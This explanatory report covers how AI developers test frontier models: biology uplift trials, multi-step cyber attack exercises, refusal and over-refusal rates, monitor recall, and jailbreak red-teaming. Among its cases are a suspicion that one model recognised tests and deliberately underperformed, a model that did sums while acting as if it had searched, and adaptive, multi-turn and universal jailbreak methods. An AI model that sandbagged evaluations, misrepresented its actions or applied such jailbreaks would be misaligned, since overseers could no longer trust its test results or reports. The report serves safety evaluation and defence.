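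Often the evidence neither establishes nor rules out that a model has reached a capability threshold. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that browses and acts on a user's behalf, it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability anyway. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI later concluded that Astra did meet the definition. Anthropic, by contrast, judged that Mythos 5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers new ones. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models and warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

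At the High threshold, as in the scoring of refusals, too much protection seems a smaller error than too little, because in biology the first proof that a model is dangerous might be an attack. This precautionary rule becomes harder to apply as models approach the maximum scores on tests, because a developer can rule out a dangerous capability only if the model fails hard tests.

### Trials with people

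An uplift study measures whether access to a model makes people more successful at a task, which written tests don't measure directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so any systematic difference between the groups comes from the model.

OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind and described it in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that would not refuse to answer. Everyone answered written questions covering the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the average score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among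 the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each arm, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

Someone with a good written plan may still fail to carry out the experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The participants used either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

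The novices with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (less likely than without AI) to 2.62 times.

This is the most direct evidence on the High threshold, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology while the trial was under way. The result gives some reason to doubt that written tests translate into laboratory success. But so few people finished in either group that the main comparison could hardly have detected anything but a very large effect, and the range extends to 2.62, so a worrying effect is still possible. The result also applies to the models of mid-2025, and a trial like this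 takes months to run and analyse, by which time developers have released stronger models. Such trials may be of more lasting use for checking whether the presumed bottlenecks are the real ones, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests.

### Attacks that take hours or days

Cybersecurity testers can test a model's capacity for harm much more directly, by letting it attack a copy of real software or a simulated network. The older tests were short puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had chosen the 63 challenges in its latest set because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. Sol scored 96.7% on them, and by September OpenAI had retired the set.

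The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses longer exercises. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, AISI gave Sol a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally able, a gap at least that wide would still appear about one time in 14. A second network, Doing Life, is about as difficult overall but has antivirus software on every machine and outdated protocols disabled. Sol never completed it, although it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts.

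AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, meaning no active defenders, little monitoring and slow responses, provided that it already had a way in and someone had told it to attack. AISI also warned that its simulations are materially simpler and smaller than real company networks. The result therefore shows a limited ability to attack networks, but not what would happen if a security team were watching.

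A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI tested Sol by having it work on widely used software, including browsers, for days at a time. Sol found promising flaws and gained partial control of some programs, but never produced a complete working attack. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI counted these results as evidence that Sol had not reached the Critical threshold.

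Eight weeks later, OpenAI reported a different outcome for Astra. In a laboratory, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

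These successes are strong evidence because the task was nearly the same as the danger described in the threshold. But they cover only a few targets, while the definition refers to "many". Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest class. The Critical designation therefore involves some extrapolation, which is reasonable for a model that had just broken into a current browser unaided.

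### Effort and computing budget

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. OpenAI aims to match what the attacker in its threat model could achieve, so it uses the strongest settings and the best available scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task).

Much depends on how many attempts the testers allow. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

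1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt at a task has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. Its average success rate can therefore be much lower than the share of tasks it solves at least once. In Irregular's results for 11 long cyber tasks, Sol succeeded in 28% of its attempts on average but solved 7 of the 11 tasks at least once.

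The figure that matters most depends on the attacker. For someone searching code in private, it is the chance of at least one success. OpenAI measures first-attempt success on a test of website attacks, partly because repeated attempts on a live system are hard to hide. Reliability probably matters most for a novice in a laboratory, who may need days to learn that a piece of advice was wrong.

The time limit and the length of the model's reasoning also affect the score. OpenAI now plots many results as a curve across levels of reasoning effort, and for one test of working attacks it reported results under both two-hour and six-hour limits. A curve that is still rising at the largest budget suggests that the model could score higher with a larger one, which a single score would not show.

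Results for the same model can also differ between reports. In July, Irregular reported that Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) in its test of attacks on current software and hardware. In September, OpenAI listed 34 of 226 (about 15%) on the same test. The set of challenges had grown, and the setup may also have changed. Anyone comparing models therefore needs results from the same round of testing.

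A helpful-only version does not always give the highest score. On the protein-mutation test, Astra's ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher figure. When refusals do not limit a model's score, small differences in training or chance can decide which version does better, so careful testers try more than one.

### Results from newer models

Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, passed the same three High tests in biology as GPT-5.6 and failed the same one. With refusals counted as correct, it scored 63.1% on virology, 63.5% on the unpublished procedures and 45.4% on the published ones. OpenAI attributes most of the apparent jumps in Astra's scores to counting refusals as correct, because Astra refused more often than earlier models.

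For Critical, OpenAI kept the AAV test and added three that use unpublished laboratory data, which no model can have seen in training. The new tests cover the protein mutations, how well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells, and how a virus that infects bacteria evolves. Astra reached none of the thresholds. It scored 0.40 on the mutation test, where the threshold was 0.60, and its best version scored 0.45 on the coronavirus test, where the threshold was 0.75. OpenAI set the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. They are informed guesses about where danger begins, and no group of human experts took the same tests to provide a baseline.

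OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as the company's new frontier model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model gained full control in 53.5% of attempts on browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

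Tests of the new OpenAI model's biology capabilities gave conflicting results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that the model did slightly worse on OpenAI's tests for its High capability threshold and slightly better on those for its Critical threshold. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found mixed results, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. Differences in tasks and elicitation could produce the same pattern, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

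In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic again had to decide whether the model had reached CB-2. According to MCNAIR's outside review of that decision, this depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts or greatly speed up their work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, before Mythos 5 existed. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which thezvi reports is about level with GPT-6.2 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many general benchmarks. Such an index can help with a relative assessment, but it doesn't show whether either model has a particular dangerous skill.

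*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months. It used multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge in chemistry and biology, and found that this knowledge had increased within every family. But models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted attempts to extract harmful help.

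## How often do safeguards stop ordinary harmful requests?

Most people who want harmful help from a model probably type the request, perhaps with an excuse, and try again if the model declines, rather than design an elaborate attack. A capability score doesn't show what these people would get, so developers test how the model itself responds to such requests and, separately, how many of them the surrounding monitors catch.

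### Refusal tests

In a refusal test, testers send a model a fixed set of requests and grade each answer. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took its biology prompts from synthetic examples kept out of training, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make safeguards fail) and real traffic. It ran them on the model alone, without classifiers. The table compares Sol with three earlier models on severe requests, dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) and harmless requests.

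| Prompts | What counts as a success | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | The answer is "not unsafe" | 0.900 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.943 |
| Dual-use | The answer is "not unsafe" | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.911 |
| Harmless | The model does not over-refuse | 0.848 | 0.696 | 0.917 | 0.989 |

Sol's "not unsafe" score of 0.943 means that 5.7% of its answers to severe prompts broke OpenAI's policy. The public would not get dangerous help at that rate, because the filters were off during the test and some of the prompts came from people trying to cause failures. Answers counted as "not unsafe" include refusals, harmless partial answers, and answers too muddled to be useful.

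OpenAI describes the change from GPT-5.5 as a slight safety regression, though some of it may be chance. If the two results were independent samples, each model would have to answer about 1,600 prompts before a gap of 1.5 percentage points could be clearly distinguished from chance. OpenAI does not state how many prompts it used.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first two rows of the table, so testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the model should have answered. GPT-5.4 scored six points higher than GPT-5.2 on severe prompts but refused 30% of the harmless ones, twice as many as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 refused only about 8% of the harmless prompts, and its score on severe prompts barely changed. Developers can evidently improve one score without making the other much worse, at least when they train on borderline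 cases, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6.

Across the industry, models that refuse more harmful prompts still tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between refusal rates on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that resembled them. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can avoid refusing and still give a wrong or incomplete answer, and adds separate ratings for helpfulness and correctness. Without such ratings, a developer could cut a model's over-refusal rate by training it to give vague replies.

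### The graders

Testers usually have another AI model grade the answers, since a large test can produce thousands of them. These graders are good at recognising a plain refusal. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, the grader agreed with human annotators in 95 of 100 sampled cases. The grader in *ALTSTEER* (2026) matched the human majority 99.0% of the time on whether a model had refused, but 91.3% on whether it had offered a constructive alternative.

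The danger of an answer is harder to grade. Jin and colleagues compared their grader with three experts in chemical and biological risk. On a 100-point scale, the grader scored the models' defences 23.8 points higher than the experts did, and the harmfulness of the models' answers 18.4 points higher. But it ranked the results in roughly the same order as the experts did, so the team uses it only to rank models.

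Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a small failure rate. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, and the grader catches all of them but also marks 4% of the safe answers as unsafe. The measured failure rate would be about 6%, and two-thirds of the recorded failures would be the grader's mistakes. Graders can also miss unsafe answers. Business Standard, summarising Anthropic's advice on safety tests, gives the example of a grader that passes a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

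### What the monitors catch

Monitor recall is the share of harmful exchanges that a monitoring system flags. OpenAI measured it for GPT-5.6 on difficult cases that specialists had checked. These were borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigations team, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use. The complete system flagged 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

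The monitor missed about one in 20 biology cases and one in five cybersecurity cases. The miss rate for cybersecurity is probably higher in part because defensive security work closely resembles an attack.

#### Combining the two layers

To get harmful help, a user needs the model to comply and the monitor to miss it. The chance of both is

P(model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the model failed)

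For example, Sol has a 5.7% failure rate on severe biology prompts, and the biology monitor has a 5.2% miss rate. If the two fail independently, the combined failure rate is 0.057 × 0.052, or about 0.3%. If their failures are fully correlated, the model fails in every exchange the monitor misses, and the combined rate is 5.2%, about 17 times as high.

The truth most likely lies between these. OpenAI trained the two layers separately, which should help, but both respond to the same conversation, so a request that looks like routine vaccine research may get past both for the same reason.

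OpenAI also reports recall separately for users' prompts and for the model's answers, and these figures suggest how strong such a correlation can be. In cybersecurity, recall is 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for answers. If these figures and the overall figure cover the same cases, and the overall figure counts a flag on either part, independent failures would leave only 5% of cases unflagged. The system missed 19.4%, almost as many as the 20.2% it would have missed by checking answers alone. In biology, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 1.3%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. These checks belong to one monitoring system, so they probably share more weaknesses than the model and the monitor do. Still, a developer would be unwise to multiply failure rates together without evidence that the layers fail independently.

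A more basic problem with the illustration is that the 5.7% and the 5.2% come from different sets of cases, and neither set shows how often the monitor misses the answers on which the model fails. To find that out, testers would have to send the same requests through the full system and count the harmful answers that reach the user.

### False alarms

A monitor could get perfect recall by flagging everything, so its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless exchanges that it flags) matters just as much. OpenAI does not report this rate alongside its recall figures.

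In a second illustration, a monitor checks a million exchanges, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. It flags 94.8% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones. The false-alarm rate and the proportion of harmful exchanges are invented.

| | Exchanges | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the monitor correctly clears 99% of harmless exchanges. If the developer cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, more than nine alarms in ten would still be false. Harmless exchanges are so common that wrongly flagging a tiny share of them produces more alarms than catching nearly all of the harmful ones.

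The large share of false alarms is one reason to put a slower, more careful monitor behind a fast one, and not to ban an account over a single alarm. If a second monitor read only the 10,094 flagged exchanges, kept the flag on all 95 real cases and wrongly kept it on 1% of the rest, about half of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes the two monitors' errors on harmless exchanges are uncorrelated.

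The number of blocks is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they also hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, by contrast, produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust. If that is right, and users made similar requests of both models, most of the blocks that disappeared were unnecessary.

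### Deployment simulation

Developers fill refusal tests with difficult prompts, so the results don't show how often a model will misbehave in everyday use. OpenAI tries to forecast this before release by simulating deployment, a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next answer. Automatic graders count the bad answers of each kind to produce the forecast. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

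OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy about 8.6 times in every 100,000 answers. It expected the model to produce about as much prohibited content overall as GPT-5.5, with two changes that were unlikely to be noise. Prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2-fold for the simulation's estimates of prohibited content, so a simulated rate of 12 per 100,000 could mean a real rate of 10 or about 14. OpenAI measured this error by having GPT-5.5 answer again in its own past conversations and comparing the results with what it had done originally. This tests how accurately the simulation reproduces a known deployment, but it doesn't test the forecast for Sol, which also depends on whether people use the new model as they used the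 old one.

Williams and colleagues checked forecasts for earlier models, with mixed results. In 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's usual tests with challenging prompts got it right seven times, about what would be expected by chance. Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average.

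The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

Other blind spots will be harder to remove. The simulation covers only one new answer, so the user never reacts to what the new model has written. It also depends on the same imperfect graders as other tests. It will usually miss very rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no example. Serious biological misuse may well be that rare, so developers still need to test models with direct requests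 for help with it.

The sample also leaves out some of the users most relevant to this question. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI train on their data, and they excluded temporary chats and API traffic, which someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to prefer.

### Harm that develops over a conversation

Most refusal tests send the model a single message. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it, and single-message refusal rates are among the measures it criticizes most. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes an example in which a user presents a romance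 scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could seem innocent, and only the whole conversation reveals the intention to target vulnerable people.

Anthropic also objects to treating refusal as the right answer. A model that declined every question about suicide would score very well on a refusal test but would fail to direct people to human help when they needed it.

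In earlier tests of how its models respond to users at risk, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages involving clear risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In longer conversations, the rates were 56% for Opus 4.1 and 86% for Opus 4.5, so the single-message test showed little of the difference between them.

A study by the technology company Cisco found a similar mismatch when testers were more hostile, rephrasing refused requests, adopting personas and escalating step by step. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.7% of the time, but longer attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Single-prompt scores were therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle longer attacks.

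Some of the usual increase comes from how failures are counted. Anthropic counts a simulated conversation as a failure if any answer in it is inappropriate, whereas OpenAI's tests of long mental-health conversations measure the share of individual answers that comply with its policy. If each of a model's answers independently had a 98% chance of being acceptable, the model would score 98% by OpenAI's method but fail about 18% of ten-answer conversations by Anthropic's. Anthropic's method seems to reflect the risk better when one bad answer is enough to do harm, because a real user also has ten chances to get one.

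In tests of whole conversations, an AI model usually plays the user, and Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* cautions that these simulated users are imperfect stand-ins for real people. The same guidance suggests at least 1,000 items for a single-message test but only 100 for a complex test of conversations, which take longer to run and grade. With 100 conversations, a score of 86% is uncertain by about seven points either way, so developers still need single-message tests to detect small changes between versions of a model.

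## How do safeguards hold up against determined attackers?

Besides rephrasing refused requests, a determined attacker may study the safeguards, record what gets through, write software to try thousands of variations, and open a new account after a ban. They are looking for a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have prevented. Developers also look for jailbreaks, through red teaming, and often report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited help.

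That rate depends on the attacker as well as the safeguards. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models out of 100 for how well they resisted different attacks. Against a fixed set of known jailbreaks, Grok 4.1 scored 99.1 and GPT-5 scored 98.8, which would suggest that the two were equally robust. Against an adaptive attack, which changes its next attempt according to the model's last reply, GPT-5 scored 75 and Grok 4.1 scored 38. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which tested 7,826 harmful requests, most of the successful attacks were also adaptive, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked.

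### Specifying the attacker and the goal

A useful report of an attack test therefore states the attackers' skill, time, computing budget and knowledge of the defences, and whether the developer could ban them. The model's settings also matter. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it ran its safety tests at the lowest level of reasoning that users would get, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). This is probably the stricter choice, since more reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak.

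The attack budget matters most when testers report the worst case. In one test of the model alone, OpenAI measures how often it withstands every attack within a given budget, so the score can fall but not rise as the budget grows. A larger budget also gives the automatic grader more chances to make a mistake, and OpenAI treats the results as a rough guide. On this test, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5.

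Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Most concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Davies writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that a universal jailbreak lets someone carry out a harmful process over many exchanges with the model, rather than just get a single toxic answer. OpenAI gives a similar reason for prioritizing universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, where a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needed a new jailbreak, the attack would take more effort and the model would perform worse.

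The word "universal" has no fixed meaning. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) calls an attack universal if it works on at least 75% of 72 requests in one field. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) requires the attack to produce answers to all eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. An attack that worked on seven of every eight questions would meet the first definition but not the second.

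Jailbreaking a model may also make its help worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy offers some protection, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable. Testers therefore need to measure the quality of the help as well as whether the model complied.

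### Four ways of looking for jailbreaks

Expert red teams are the best source of new kinds of attack. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). For GPT-5.6, it gave four private organisations more than a month to test the model, starting on 3 June 2026. Many of these testers had attacked earlier OpenAI models and could build on that experience. However, the result depends on a few people, and another team might have found more or less.

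Automated red teaming is easier to repeat, so it is better for comparing models. Timm and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, built a toolkit that combines 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. On each model, they tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The table shows the number of attacks that were universal in at least one of these fields.

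| Model | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each field |

The differences between models are far too large to be due to chance. The choice of attacker also made a large difference. Expert selection raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The automatic graders missed nearly a quarter of the successful answers in a sample that people checked, so the true counts may be higher. The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has the toolkit. They also leave out adaptive attacks, which the team considered too expensive to run at this scale.

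Public bounties bring in people a developer would not have thought to hire. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes one that OpenAI opened in April for GPT-5.5. It offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get answers to five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Applicants needed relevant experience, and only the Codex desktop application was in scope.

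If nobody wins a $25,000 jailbreak bounty, the developer can't easily tell whether the safeguards were strong or the participants made little effort. A tester who expected to spend 100 hours for a one-in-ten chance of winning would earn an average of $25 an hour, which few specialists would accept. Someone with a working jailbreak might also prefer to keep it. A bounty is therefore more informative when someone wins it, or when the organiser records how long participants tried.

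Testing after release covers new attacks and changes to the product. OpenAI runs automated red teaming throughout deployment. It also reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes the weaknesses behind them and retests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated searches, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Retrying old jailbreaks can show whether known weaknesses have returned, but finding unknown ones requires new searches.

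### Why testers see more than attackers

OpenAI gave the private red teams for GPT-5.6 information that ordinary customers don't see. Their interface behaved like the product but also showed the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. AISI, the British government's testing body, also received the exact wording of the monitor's policy.

The extra access partly makes up for the testers' lack of time. OpenAI released the model five weeks after the private teams began, whereas attackers can keep working for as long as the model is available. Attackers might slowly work out by trial and error what the testers could see directly. Inside information also helps the developer find out why an attack worked and fix more than that one example.

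Results are harder to interpret when testers know more about the safeguards than outsiders do. Their failure is stronger evidence for the safeguards than an outsider's failure, but if they succeed in six hours, an outsider of equal skill would probably need longer. Testers may also have accounts that the developer has agreed not to ban, so their results leave out the effect of bans, one of the main defences against someone who makes thousands of suspicious requests.

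### The attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, measured on Nvidia A100 chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That is about a month of computing on 1,000 such chips. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. To solve a task, the attacker had to keep getting past all the safeguards until the task was done.

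| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, first set of safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after repairs | 0% |

The first two rows show that this jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the attacks on Claude Opus 4. The fall from 83.0% to 10.0% means the first safeguards stopped about seven-eighths of the tasks the attacker could otherwise have solved.

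The safeguards could have stopped seven tasks in eight while catching far fewer than seven-eighths of the harmful steps. If a task takes 100 steps, the safeguards have an independent 2% chance of blocking each one, and a single block ends the attempt, they would stop about seven tasks in eight. Long tasks therefore favour the defender, and a short request that needed only one or two answers could be much more likely to get through.

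The 0% result covers only one attack, which OpenAI knew about when it made the repairs. The repairs fixed a real problem, but the result doesn't show whether a different attack would succeed.

In every round of testing that OpenAI describes, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. Some let the model work independently for long stretches to find software flaws and write attacks, apparently without reducing its performance on public tests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

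The two results are compatible because OpenAI tested whether a known attack still worked after repairs, while AISI tested whether skilled people could find a new attack on the latest version. AISI's testers could also see how the safeguards reacted and adapt to each repair, and they may have tried ideas that the automated search never reached.

AISI's result is more relevant for estimating what a skilled and persistent attacker could do. If the repairs had fixed the underlying weaknesses, the later rounds should have found nothing or taken much longer. Every later round found something. OpenAI does not report how long each round took, which would show whether successive repairs were at least making the work harder.

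Since then, OpenAI has put more effort into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, before any classifier is applied. The improvement is large, but it was measured on a prepared set of attacks and doesn't show how much it would slow down a team like AISI's.

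### What zero successes can show

Suppose that testers make *n* independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success. The probability that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with no successes, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If 1,000 attacks of one kind all fail, testers can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 0.3%.

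Timm and colleagues use the rule to set the minimum costs for Fable 5 and Sol, and their test shows that a bound of 0.3% may rule out little. Their toolkit can produce more than 100 million valid combinations. If 0.3% of them worked, there would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks, even though a random sample of 1,000 had found none. An attacker who also made 1,000 random attempts would have a 95% chance of finding one. To offer much reassurance, testers therefore need to make far more attempts than they expect attackers to make.

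The rule also assumes that attackers will use the same mix of attacks as the testers, in the same proportions. But adaptive attackers drop what fails, vary what nearly works, and choose each attempt based on how the safeguards responded to the last one, so *p* changes as they learn. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, the chance of success on the next request may be close to 100%, both for them and for anyone they share it with.

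Sol resisted all 1,500 attacks that Timm and colleagues tried in July, which would put the success rate for that mix of attacks below 0.2%. AISI had broken earlier versions of the same safeguards within hours. Repairs that OpenAI made in between may explain some of the difference, but AISI was not sampling from a prepared list, so no number of failed attacks from that list could have set an upper limit on its chance of success.

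### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic has published the longest series of trials with human attackers. Its Constitutional Classifiers check requests and answers against written rules about permitted and prohibited content. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* summarises the first trial, in which Anthropic invited 183 researchers to attack a prototype over two months, with rewards of up to $15,000. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying. To succeed, a single jailbreak had to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none did.

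The prototype also refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power, so it was not practical to use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an updated version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reported that this version was similarly robust in tests using synthetic attacks, which are generated for testing. However, the 3,000 hours of human testing were spent on the prototype, and a change that lets more harmless requests through could also let through some harmful ones.

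Cunningham and colleagues later used paid testers and eight questions to compare four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions, and a universal jailbreak when it got such answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
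| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the first system's. Anthropic had therefore fixed the practical problems of the 2025 prototype with no sign that the safeguards had weakened.

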